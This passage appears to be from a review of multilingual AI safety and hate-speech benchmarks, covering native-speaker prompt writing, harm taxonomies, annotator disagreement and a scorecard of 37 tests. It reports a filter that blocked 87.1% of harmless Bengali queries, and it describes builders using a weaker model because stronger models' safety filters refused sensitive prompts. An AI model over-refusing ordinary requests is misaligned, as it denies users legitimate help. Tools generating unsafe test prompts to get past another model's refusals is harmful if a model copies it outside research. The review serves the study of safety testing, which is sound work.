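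Qwen3Guard's score of 83% on the same Tamil text suggests that much of the harm survived translation. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because about 77% of the items in the set are unsafe. A system that flagged everything would have a precision of 77% and a recall of 100%:

F1 = 2 × 0.77 × 1 / (0.77 + 1) ≈ 0.87

That is higher than the average score of any system in the comparison. WildGuard's performance still collapsed. It missed nearly every unsafe item, so it is no use on this text, whatever the quality of the Tamil. But the items express what people said in Singlish on web forums, so we don't know how WildGuard would handle abuse that Tamil speakers write themselves.

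### Prompts that native speakers wrote

IndoSafety, by Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, tests whether chatbots give harmful answers, so it doesn't measure moderation directly. Its builders faced the same choices, however, and recorded them in unusual detail. They took five general areas of risk from an existing English taxonomy and added a sixth for Indonesia, with seven categories:

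- ethnic groups and cultural practices;
- historical controversies;
- Indonesian people and organisations;
- distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy;
- support for regional separatism;
- religions and beliefs;
- the supernatural.

For the general areas, the team machine-translated English prompts, and a native speaker corrected and localised them. A Social Security number became a NIK, Indonesia's identity number, and an uncle called DeShawn became Slamet. In a racist prompt, "Africans" became "Papuans". This last replacement took more thought than changing a name, because the speaker had to know which Indonesian group faces comparable prejudice.

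For the Indonesian area, the team wrote 321 prompts by hand. It first listed ethnic groups island by island, the six officially recognised religions, and local beliefs such as Kejawen in Java and Marapu, to avoid writing only about the largest groups. A language model then produced more prompts in the same style, which people checked, bringing the total to 1,042. About seven in ten of the specifically Indonesian prompts therefore began as a model's imitation of local writing. The team chose a less capable model because the safety filters of stronger ones blocked the sensitive material.

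Azmi and colleagues also prepared 500 of the prompts in five varieties: formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers edited machine drafts of the last four. Because the five versions have the same content, differences in results between them can't come from the choice of topic. SahabatAI, a model made for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers to 14% of the formal prompts, 20% of the colloquial ones, 27% of the Javanese and 35% of the Sundanese. GPT-4o's rate was 9% to 12% in every variety except Minangkabau, where it was 19%. Unlike SahabatAI, the Southeast Asian model Sailor2 was less safe in formal Indonesian (40%) than in colloquial (33%).

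If SahabatAI had been tested only in formal Indonesian, it would have appeared much safer than it is for Sundanese users. The size of the gap is less certain, because GPT-4o judged which answers were unsafe, and Azmi and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones only in the two Indonesian varieties. Any mistakes it made in reading Javanese or Sundanese answers would distort the comparison with Indonesian.

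A larger project, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), asked native speakers to write about their own countries from scratch. The team collected 1,338 cultural topics from seven Southeast Asian countries, and annotators then wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them, each in both English and a local language. These pairs help separate the effect of the language from that of the subject. Across 20 models, scores were about six points out of 100 lower on the local-language versions than on the English ones.

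Local subject matter alone made surprisingly little difference. GPT-4o scored 98.9 on the English versions of these prompts, compared with 94.9 on a general English safety set. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Prompts written by native speakers about local subjects can evidently still be easy to classify. A likely reason is that people asked to write an unsafe prompt make the harm plain, whereas people who attack a neighbour online often hint at it.

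Another part of the set was much harder. It contains requests for fake news or instructions that promote things people should not do in a particular country, and GPT-4o scored only 65.2 on it even in English. The labels may explain some of that drop. Annotators often disagreed about this part, and the builders counted disputed requests as safe, which leaves a smaller share of unsafe requests and tends to lower this measure. Still, the contrast between the two parts is evidence that having a native speaker write a test does not by itself make it hard.

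### Where the list of harms comes from

Azmi and colleagues say their Indonesian categories came from discussions with experts and a reading of the literature, but they do not identify the experts. The procedure behind *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is much easier to follow. The test covers ten countries, each with its own language. For each country, it has 25 subcategories of harm shared by all ten, such as voice phishing, and 25 specific to that country. Those specific to South Korea include fraud involving *jeonse*, a housing system in which the tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit.

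A language model with web search proposed ten local subcategories in each of five areas of harm. Another model screened them until it had approved seven. Two native speakers then rated those seven, and the five with the best average rank stayed. The speakers could reject a proposal or rank it lower, but they had no way to add a harm that the search had missed. They might never get to mention an insult or a type of fraud that is well known in conversation but has left few traces online.

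The same pairs of speakers also chose the items for a second test, of cultural sensitivity. Each item contains a local taboo within an ordinary request, such as a plan that involves someone in Türkiye throwing bread away, and the chatbot should notice the problem without a hint. Ten leading models recognised 83% of the sensitivities when a short request made them obvious, but only 50% when they were part of a longer task. Direct questions about customs are therefore not a reliable way to test whether a system will apply its local knowledge to real posts.

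Models averaged 70% on the longer tasks for the United States and 38% for India. For the non-European languages, models did better when the same scenario was in English, so part of the problem was difficulty with the local language rather than ignorance of the custom. Models made for a particular country did not close the gap, and most of the 27 that Choi and colleagues tested scored below 15%.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its harm categories from law. GPT-5 extracted categories and rules from 17 regulatory sources on AI in 13 jurisdictions, working in the original languages. Legal professionals and three graduate researchers in AI regulation then compared the results with the sources. Anyone can trace a category to a published text and dispute how it was interpreted, which is an advantage over relying on "discussions with experts".

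Regulation covers only what legislators have thought to regulate, however, and no AI statute lists current insults. Most of the 13 language settings are also well-resourced, such as French, German and Japanese. To set the gold labels, Zhao and colleagues had five models judge each item and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. This removes careless labels, but it probably also removes items that confuse models because they depend on local knowledge.

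Tests based on local culture also reflect local law. RabakBench follows Singapore's constitution and its guidelines on fair employment to decide which groups are protected. Neither mentions sexuality, so the labelling instructions classify abuse of gay people as insults, whereas abuse of a religion counts as hate. This doesn't affect the scores in the table above, which count any kind of unsafe text. In Indonesia, Azmi and colleagues treat support for separatism as a harm, and they judge chatbots' answers partly by whether publication might break government rules. People in Papua who argue peacefully for independence would be unlikely to agree that their posts are harmful.

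Tasawong and colleagues handled a similar difficulty more openly. Some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. Insulting the family is a crime there, while criticising it is legal but offends many people. The team gave such items a third label, "sensitive", instead of forcing a decision. Existing guard models can only answer "safe" or "harmful", so for scoring the team counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive chatbot answers as harmful. Because the items are labelled, anyone who disagrees with that choice can find them and score them differently.

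### Letting the people affected define the harm

A test that takes its definitions from national law also adopts the state's view of who deserves protection. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) deliberately took its definition from another source. The team included the anthropologist Sahana Udupa, who studies extreme speech, her term for speech that pushes the limits of civil language in a particular place. The dataset has 20,297 social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Fact-checkers, who deal with rumours and incitement daily and know the communities they harm, helped gather and label the passages.

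The labels reflect an anthropologist's view of power. Derogatory speech is uncivil and may be aimed at a group or at the powerful, such as politicians or the state. Exclusionary speech tries to shut out people who are historically disadvantaged. Dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of setting off violence. In one experiment, the researchers treated only exclusionary and dangerous passages as candidates for removal. Under that rule, a politely worded argument for expelling a minority is a candidate for removal but a foul-mouthed attack on a minister is not, although a scale of rudeness would rank the attack as worse. The researchers also found that classifiers trained on one country's passages were generally of little use in another, which they attributed to cultural differences.

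*The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) covers gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. It comes from Uli, a project of the Indian civic technology group Tattle and its partners. The annotators were activists and researchers who identified as women or as members of the LGBTQIA community in South Asia, so they knew this abuse from experience. They answered three questions about each post, two of which were whether it is gendered abuse when it is aimed at a person of a marginalised gender or sexuality and whether it is gendered abuse when it is not. A remark about someone's clothes may be harmless in one case and threatening in the other, and a single label for the text would hide that difference.

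Two more recent projects asked specialists to write material themselves. In the pilot of Google's Amplify Initiative (2025), 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda produced 8,091 prompts in seven languages, meant to draw bad answers out of a chatbot. The experts included physicians, bankers, anthropologists and human rights advocates. In Singapore's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge in late 2024, people from nine Asian countries tried to make chatbots produce stereotypes about their own societies. The organisers invited specialists in fields such as sociology and linguistics to the in-person part. Both projects tested what chatbots say, as IndoSafety does, so their prompts would need rewriting before they could stand in for platform posts. Their records of which stereotypes and rumours local people worry about would be easier to reuse.

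### What different specialists notice

Linguists and language professionals have mostly changed how items sound. The Malay group in Singapore rejected translations that an outsider would have considered good, because the spelling was too correct for an angry post. Speakers of Javanese and Sundanese edited the machine drafts for IndoSafety. Such corrections reduce what Messick called irrelevant difficulty. They can also change which systems score well, because software trained mainly on standard text handles colloquial spelling poorly.

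Sociologists and anthropologists are more useful for deciding what a test contains. They ask which groups are targets, who holds power over whom, and what happened the last time somebody used a certain phrase in public. Their knowledge is relevant to decisions such as whether to separate derogatory from exclusionary speech, or whether to include politics among the targets. AfriHate does include politics, although language researchers and native speakers made that decision. Asking social scientists only to review completed items therefore wastes most of what they know.

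Activists and fact-checkers can explain how abusive language is currently used. Slurs change quickly, partly because people invent new ones to get past filters, and someone who reads abuse every week will know the new terms before they reach dictionaries or academics. The followers who filled in AfriHate's anonymous form also supplied this kind of knowledge. Tests that rely on it need regular updating. Activists may also recognise the abuse their own organisation works on more readily than other kinds.

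Nobody should rely too much on these job titles. Choi and colleagues required their annotators to have expertise in at least one of six fields, including linguistics, social science and computer science, so a country's two annotators could both be computer scientists. A report should state which decisions each person made.

None of these projects built the same test with and without specialists and compared the results, so the value of the specialists' work is unmeasured. The records show that specialists changed spellings, categories and search terms, and the changes usually look sensible. But it is unclear whether a careful native speaker with no special training would have made most of them too.

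### Who gets to speak for a country

About two thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic safety test that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, came from Egypt. Egypt has fewer than a quarter of the people in Arab countries, and everyday speech in Cairo differs a good deal from that in Casablanca or Baghdad.

The imbalance can matter more than the share suggests when a majority decides. Suppose a builder draws three annotators at random from a large pool that is two-thirds Egyptian. The chance that at least two of them are Egyptian is

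(2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27 ≈ 74%

If Egyptians find an item harmless and Moroccans find it insulting, the label would therefore match the Egyptian reading about three times in four, and it would not show that there had been a disagreement.

Such a test is still useful outside Egypt. A threat to burn down a church reads the same across the region, and Egyptian Arabic is widely understood because of films and television. The test is less useful for slang, jokes and content about local minorities. A company that operates in Morocco could use it for open threats, but a good score wouldn't show how well the company's moderation handles Moroccan insults. Muhammad and colleagues avoided this problem by making separate sets for Moroccan and Algerian Arabic, with separate annotators. Choi and colleagues included only one Arabic-speaking country, the United Arab Emirates, and say their design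 can't separate the effect of a language from that of a country.

Equal quotas would also be imperfect, since a panel with one member from each Arab country would give Djibouti as much weight as Egypt. Publishing each annotator's label and where they come from would help more, because a Moroccan user could then see which items divided the panel and ask Moroccans about those. Muhammad and colleagues do release the individual labels.

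This concern is greater with small panels. XL-SafetyBench has two annotators for India, both working in Hindi. All the project's annotators needed at least a bachelor's degree, and Choi and colleagues, who collected no socioeconomic information, concede that such a group may not represent every perspective. Two graduates can reliably tell when a sentence is unnatural, but they are less likely to know how farm labourers in Bihar insult each other, or to feel an insult aimed at a caste that isn't theirs. The two often disagreed about how specifically local an item was, and averaging their ranks produced a decision without adding any knowledge. AfriHate's online form reached more people, but only those who follow influencers.

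Widening the panel costs money. Mustafa and Wu observe that tests for low-resource languages often need several institutions and outside funding, and AfriHate had both. Its main funder was the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and a Canadian government agency jointly set up. AfriHate also depended on free access to Twitter for researchers, which has since ended, so its data collection would be harder to repeat today. Some projects can pay for linguists. Mustafa and Wu point to BharatBench, a test of general ability for which in-house linguists worked on 22 Indian languages, but note that no safety test for those languages has attempted anything on that scale.

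RabakBench reduced the need for human labelling by having people label 50 items and models label the rest, but the MRT example shows the risk of this approach. A builder with a small budget would probably do best to spend it on the definitions, the instructions to the labelling models and the items on which those models disagree. Specialists are scarce, and labelling obvious threats is a poor use of their time.

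The work can also be distressing, and fair pay doesn't change that. Muhammad and colleagues paid more than the minimum wage and let annotators stop at any time. Chua and colleagues let people opt out of sensitive tasks, and Choi and colleagues warned annotators about the content in advance. The problem is harder for projects like Uli, where the annotators' judgement is valuable because they belong to the groups that the posts attack. Annotators need the right to stop, but it may also affect the labels. If the people whom the abuse hurts most stop first, the gold labels will come from those who mind it least.

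## Labelling studies: who judges the content, and what changes

If specialists or local people notice things in a post that others miss, a test's gold labels will depend on who sets them. To find out how much, researchers have given the same posts to different kinds of people and compared the answers. Because the posts stay the same, these studies come closer to testing expertise than the construction records do, but most of them used English posts.

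### What kappa measures

Two annotators can agree often by luck when one label is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators look for scams in 1,000 posts. Each flags 20 posts, but they have only five of these in common. They therefore disagree about 30 posts and agree about 970, or 97%. Two people who each flagged 2% of the posts at random would agree 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of the time, so

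κ = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.23

If each had flagged half of the posts, the same 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94.

Real labels show the same pattern. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), kappa for scams averaged 0.25 across languages, although raw agreement exceeded 97%. When annotators chose between hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.65.

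Kappa is least informative about rare categories, which may be the ones that a local expert asked for. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four people labelled 158 segments of Punjabi songs. Their kappa was 0.84 for profanity and 0.67 for misogyny but very low for casteism. Casteism hardly occurred in the sample, so the low figure doesn't show whether the annotators could recognise it. The builders would need to find more examples to test that.

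### Activists and crowd workers

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared how specialists and lay annotators labelled 6,909 English tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The specialists were feminist and anti-racism activists, and the lay annotators were workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks.

| Share of tweets | Racist | Sexist | Both | Neither |
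|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 5.8% | 19.0% | 1.5% | 71.9% |
| Crowd workers, unanimous tweets only | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 85.2% |

The activists found less hate speech than the crowd did. Agreement between the activists and the crowd's majority vote was only 0.34 (kappa), but it was 0.70 on the tweets that the crowd workers labelled unanimously. Waseem therefore proposed leaving the clear cases to amateurs and asking experts mainly about the tweets on which amateurs disagree.

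The study shows that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but it is weak evidence that the activists were right. With the features Waseem judged best, a classifier reached an F1 of 91 on the activists' labels and 84 on the crowd's. Waseem scored each classifier against the same kind of labels it had learned from, so a high score shows that the labels were predictable, not that they were correct. The activists' labels were also easier to predict because more of them were "neither". A simple baseline scored 78 on the activists' labels and 71 on the crowd's, so the classifier improved on it by about 13 points on both.

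The activists, unlike the crowd workers, could also skip a tweet if they were unsure. For privacy, Waseem treated the activists as a single annotator, so we can't tell how often they disagreed with each other. Other evidence suggests that specialists do disagree. An earlier dataset that Waseem had helped to build included 2,876 of the same tweets, and the new labels matched the old ones poorly, with an average kappa of 0.14. (The earlier dataset had marked only 96 of these tweets as hateful, so disagreement over a few dozen could lower kappa a lot.) Mustafa and Wu also disagreed when grading safety tests. On the 12 they graded separately, they gave the same mark out of two only 51% of the time, though they were within one point 92% of the time.

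A test builder who hires experts should therefore hire more than one for each item and publish how well they agree.

### The same items in different countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts that 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hateful or not. An existing, mostly American dataset supplied 980 of the posts, and the other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube comments in the other four countries. Five people in each country judged each post, and their majority vote became that country's label.

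The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. For pairs of countries, the average was 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Lee and colleagues checked how much of this disagreement was due to nationality. They repeatedly drew two groups of five labels at random, regardless of where the annotators lived, and compared the groups' majority votes. Random groups agreed on about 81% of the posts, so most of the disagreement between two countries would have arisen between any two small panels. Nationality added about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for Singapore and South Africa, which is far more than chance would explain. A builder with money for 25 annotators should probably consider the size of each panel as well as the number of countries.

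Countries also agreed more often on the mostly American posts (80.5%) than on those gathered elsewhere (76.2%). A system's score depended on whose labels counted as correct. GPT-4, then a leading model, matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained on posts where a country's five annotators were unanimous (95% against 87%), so disagreement among Singaporeans doesn't explain it. Telling the model which country to judge for didn't help. Current models may respond better to that instruction, but a tester would still have to decide whose labels to use.

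*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, also found that geography is a limited guide to what people find offensive. It asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were, with at least three people from each of eight world regions rating every comment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 within regions and about 0.10 between them. These figures are low partly because the study deliberately drew half of its comments from those that earlier annotators had found hard to judge. Sub-Saharan Africans agreed with each other noticeably more than with outsiders, while people in China and its neighbours did not. The regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people, and a hate speech test consists largely of such comments.

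Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, in each country's main language. Each person judged 33 of 66 kinds of content, rather than real posts, by saying how large a fine the poster deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately. The countries' rankings were broadly similar, with correlations from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). The countries agreed most about the worst and mildest content. Clickbait ranked last or second to last everywhere, while the ranking of depictions of self-injury differed by as many as 45 places between countries.

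Part of that pattern follows from how rankings work. A kind of content can come last overall only if nearly every country ranks it near the bottom, while kinds with similar ratings in the middle can move many places because of small differences. With roughly 100 ratings per kind in each country, some of that movement is surely noise. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that countries rank harms differently than of which harms they disagree about.

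### Four reasons to disagree

Two annotators may give different answers because one of them did not understand the sentence. They may also differ in local knowledge, in values, or in whether they belong to the group under attack. How much weight an expert's answer deserves depends on the reason for the disagreement.

The simplest case is language competence, where a fluent speaker's reading should override that of someone who can't follow the text, whether or not the speaker has a degree. It is harder to find out who can't follow it. Davani and colleagues let people answer "I do not understand this message". North Americans, Western Europeans and Oceanians chose this for about 6% of the comments, and people in sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours for about 2%. Since the comments were in English and came from English-language websites, Americans are unlikely to have understood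 them least. People in some places may be less willing to admit confusion, so a builder should ask annotators to paraphrase a few items instead of relying on them to report what they don't understand.

Gaps in local knowledge are harder to spot, because people who lack it can still read the sentence. One post in Lee and colleagues' study contains a slur for Aboriginal Australians. The Australian and British panels labelled it hateful, while the American and Singaporean panels did not, perhaps because they didn't recognise the word. In such cases the expert's answer should usually prevail, if the expert can say what the others are missing. The builder can then share that information with the other annotators and ask them again. If they change their answers, the disagreement was about a fact; otherwise it has another cause, and the expert's knowledge won't settle it.

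Deferring to locals is complicated because they may not belong to the group a post targets. Another post in the same dataset complains that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British panels considered it hateful, but the Singaporean panel didn't. Singaporeans know the setting best, but Malays are a minority there, and the country's single label doesn't show what the Malay annotators thought, if there were any. Members of the target group know how others use such remarks against them and what tends to follow, and a linguist from outside the group has no basis for overruling them on that. But they won't all agree, so one member can't answer for everyone, and their experience doesn't by itself decide whether a remark breaks a platform's rule.

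When people disagree over values, as they do about blasphemy, an expert's answer has no special weight. Davani and colleagues showed annotators a comment asking whether growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The panels from the Arab countries, South Asia, Latin America and North America found it offensive, and the other four did not. Neither side seems to have been missing a fact, and Davani and colleagues explicitly decline to treat any culture's labels as more correct. Once the test builder has chosen a definition, though, an expert can advise on whether a particular post fits it.

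Recent work outside Europe and North America suggests that annotators often find it harder to judge a comment than to understand it. *GENDIS* (2026) covers 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. In all three countries, annotators agreed more on whether a comment was about gender than on whether it was negative, positive or neutral. Ng and colleagues likewise found lower agreement on hate speech than on sentiment in Southeast Asian languages.

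Some disagreement between annotators comes from the design of the annotation form. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), nine annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 on whether a comment was abusive but only 0.60 on its topic, mostly because many comments fitted more than one topic. Letting annotators choose several topics would probably fix this without an expert.

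In practice, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. Two members of Lee's team examined 400 posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed, and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. But a reader can miss sarcasm for lack of the language, the local background or sympathy with the speaker. The two researchers also disagreed about the reasons, with a kappa of 0.56 before discussion. Using language models as annotators doesn't avoid disagreement. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labelled Bengali social media posts, and their kappa was below 0.39 on hateful content and almost exactly zero on sarcasm.

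### Why high agreement can mislead

Annotators can also agree because they share a mistake. Three people who have never heard "banana" used as an insult will all label a post that uses it that way as harmless, and their kappa will be high. Agreement shows that similar annotators would probably give similar labels, but the labels may still lack construct validity.

The procedure for checking agreement can also raise it. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.79 between English, Urdu and Spanish annotator groups on 510 tweets. All the groups judged the tweets in English translation, after common guidelines and cultural training. The result shows that trained people from different backgrounds can apply one standard to the same English text. But if the translation weakened an Urdu insult, the score could not reflect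 any disagreement over the original wording.

HASOC, a series of hate speech competitions that began in 2019, provides a harder case. In *Annihilate Hates (Task 4, HASOC 2023)*, Ghosh, Senapati and Pal collected Facebook and YouTube comments in three languages of India. Three native speakers labelled the comments in each language, and teams then competed to build the best classifier. The table includes the scores of two teams that each used one kind of system for all three languages. One adapted a large multilingual language model, and the other used logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weights for features of the text.

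| | Kappa | Best F1 | Large model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Assamese | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Bengali | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Bodo has both the highest agreement and the best classifier. Cleaner labels may be part of the reason, since a classifier learns more from consistent examples and loses fewer points to wrong labels in the test set. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bengali has lower agreement than Assamese but a higher F1.

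The Bodo comments may have been easier to label. Logistic regression won that contest, and another team scored 0.85 with a version that looked only at which words a comment contained. If single words reveal the label, annotators will tend to agree on it too. The guidelines counted profanity as hate, which would make labelling easier for both classifiers and annotators. However, the large model had probably seen very little Bodo, which could also explain why it gained nothing over the simpler method. Removing the comments that contain the most predictive words and recalculating kappa and F1 would help to distinguish between these explanations. If both fell sharply, easy comments would be the better explanation.

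Even perfect agreement on the Bodo comments would not show that the labels are valid. The guidelines count remarks about someone's fashion sense as hate speech, along with comments that challenge the wearing of a turban or burkha. Annotators could apply those rules consistently and still produce gold labels that contradict a platform's policy. The annotators were all students aged 19 to 24 at one institute in Assam, so their agreement does not show how older speakers would read the comments.

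### What a unanimity rule removes

Some builders keep an item only if three annotators independently give the label its writer intended. Suppose that each annotator does so with probability 0.95 for a blunt threat and 0.70 for an insult that depends on local history. The shares that survive are:

0.95³ ≈ 86% and 0.70³ ≈ 34%

The filter reduces a test of 100 blunt and 100 local items to 86 blunt and 34 local ones, so the local share falls from 50% to 28%. If a system catches 95% of the blunt items and 55% of the local ones, its recall on the test rises from 75% to about 84%, although the system hasn't changed. The filter also removes most of the local items, which the builder may have consulted a sociologist to get.

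Consulting more people makes this worse. With five annotators, 77% of the blunt items are kept but only 17% of the local ones. This calculation assumes the annotators answer independently, which they won't if they all come from one town. The test then keeps insults that everyone in that town knows and drops those that nobody there knows. A narrow panel can therefore discard fewer items than a broad one but produce a less representative test.

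The figures are realistic. In a Somali hate speech dataset included in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), all the annotators agreed on only 36% of the posts. In Lee and colleagues' study, keeping only the posts on which all five countries agreed would remove 44% of them, and probably more of the locally gathered posts, on which the countries agreed less. In Waseem's study, the activists labelled 1.4% of the tweets racist, but racist tweets made up 0.7% of those on which the crowd workers were unanimous.

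There is still a good case for dropping disputed items from a functional test, where each short item is supposed to check one ability. When a system fails an item, the developer should be able to conclude that the system is at fault. If competent speakers can't agree on the answer, the item's writer could just as easily be at fault. A disputed item may be badly worded, or hateful only if the reader imagines a missing context, and most test sets can lose a few such items. The rule also takes little effort to apply, and it stops one confident expert from imposing their own reading on everyone else.

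The rule does harm because it treats all disagreement the same way. The builder should drop or rewrite an item that an annotator rejects for clumsy wording, but an item rejected because the annotator didn't know the insult may be among the best in the test. Before deleting anything, a builder can send the rejected items and the annotators' reasons to a local specialist, much as Waseem proposed using experts for tweets that crowd workers disagreed on. Items can go back into the test if the specialist can explain them and the annotators then accept them.

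### Ways to keep the disagreement

A test builder can store every annotator's answer instead of a single gold label. If six out of ten annotators call a post hateful, a system that gives it a 60% chance of being hateful matches them exactly. The tester can score other answers by the squared difference. A system that is certain the post is hateful gets an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and one that is certain it is harmless gets 0.36. This penalises misplaced confidence, but a platform still has to decide whether the post stays up. The average can also hide who disagreed, which matters if the four dissenters are the panel's only members of the targeted group.

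Reporting results by annotator group deals with that, as the American and Singaporean scores for GPT-4 show. It requires enough people in each group for a stable label, which is expensive when the group is small, and publishing annotators' religion or sexuality may put them in danger. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, which they considered too sensitive, or analyse caste, because they wanted categories that people recognise everywhere. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by how often they agree with one another, so nobody has to choose the categories in advance, but the builder must still work out what the members of each group have in common.

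It is probably most practical for a moderation test to publish clear and contested items as separate blocks with separate scores. A developer can treat failures on the clear block as errors and use the contested block to see whose reading the system follows. People have to sort the items, because harsh wording is a poor sign of what a community will dispute. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026) studied 305,217 comments, using Reddit's own marker for comments that attract many votes both for and against. Toxic comments were only 1.1 times as likely as the rest to carry the marker, whereas the rate in general news communities was 2.5 times that in India-aligned ones. The marker reflects readers' votes rather than hate speech labels, but these results suggest that a contested block built in one community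 may not suit another.

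## Reviews of existing safety tests and of their translation errors

Finding out which decisions test builders usually neglect requires comparing many tests. In September 2026, Mustafa and Wu compared 37 benchmarks that appeared between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 are safety tests, which check, for example, whether a system detects hate speech or whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. Mustafa and Wu included the other ten, which measure general ability, to compare methods.

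### A scorecard for 37 benchmarks

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine features. The table shows what earns a 0 and what earns a 2, with the average for the 27 safety tests.

| Feature | 0 points | 2 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native data | Mostly translated | Mostly written or collected in the language | 1.07 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Standard variety only | Systematic variation | 0.44 |
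| Scarcity of data | No acknowledgement | A method for dealing with it | 1.33 |
| Cultural adaptation | Western content, translated as it stands | Native design from the start | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | Western list for every country | Locally derived list | 0.81 |
| Community validation | No community involvement | Participatory design throughout | 0.78 |
| Results by language | Overall scores only | Full breakdown with analysis | 1.44 |
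| False positives | No measurement | Explicit measurement | 0.93 |
| Use in practice | Academic only | Part of a live service | 0.78 |

The totals range from 3 to 14 out of 18. RabakBench and RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages, both scored 14.

Some averages combine very different scores. For local harm categories, seven safety tests got full marks and 12 got no points. For community validation, most got one point, which means native speakers reviewed some of the material. Only RTP-LX and BengaliMoralBench, a test of moral judgement in Bengali, got two. For dialect and code-switching, 18 of the 27 got no points, although many people in South Asia and West Africa mix languages in almost every conversation.

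Ignoring false positives can also hide serious failures. Mustafa and Wu cite an experiment with a filter that uses a language model to block statistically unusual text, on the theory that attacks look odd. The filter blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries.

Of the 37 benchmarks, eight are fully native, two are fully translated, two consist of text generated by language models, and 25 mix these methods. These counts understate how common translation is, because a benchmark can count as mixed even when most of it is translated. PolyGuard, for example, was scored as mixed, although 77% of its text is machine-translated.

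Seven of the 27 safety tests focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability tests. Mustafa and Wu conclude that native data collection is better established in ability testing. They may be right, but they chose the ability tests to illustrate methods, so the difference is partly due to that selection.

### How far to trust the scores

One author scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other independently scored 12 of them. Their overall kappa was 0.43, weighted to penalise a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Agreement was good for local harm categories (0.71) and poor for native data and for dialect and code-switching (both 0.21). The finding that most safety tests import their list of harms is therefore fairly solid. The low kappa for dialect may be partly due to skewed scores, since most tests got zero and kappa can be low in such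 cases even when raters mostly agree.

The scores for native data are harder to defend. AraSafe and MultiJail both got one point, although AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers and MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages.

The second scorer also worked from summaries of the papers, so they could not catch anything the summaries left out. When the two scorers settled their disagreements, they changed 18 of the 98 scores they had both given. If the other 215 scores needed changing at the same rate, about 40 would be wrong. Mustafa and Wu sharpened the definitions of the four least reliable features and applied them to all the benchmarks, which probably fixed some of these errors, but they don't report how well two people agree under the new definitions.

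Even perfectly reliable scores would measure only how people built the tests. Mustafa and Wu give a benchmark points for native data because they think native data is better, so a high score can't be evidence that native data is better. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that higher scores lead to better moderation.

They offer only weak evidence for native authorship. They cite IndoSafety, but its gap between formal and colloquial Indonesian came from edited machine drafts of the same prompts, so it shows the effect of register rather than native authorship. They also cite FLAMES, a Chinese test built around values such as harmony and benevolence. Its prompts drew unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, against 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese tests. However, the FLAMES prompts were also designed to trick the model, while the other tests used simpler prompts, which may explain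 much of the difference.

### What the other reviews add

Lemofouet and colleagues published a systematic review in August 2026. They searched three databases and found about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and a keyword filter cut these to 242. A language model then picked 70 that met their criteria, and they kept 50. They also checked the papers the model had rejected and found none worth restoring. Their main new finding is that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions. Their search terms included Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so they probably didn't miss many tests through poor searching. But they covered only publications in English, so they could have missed local work.

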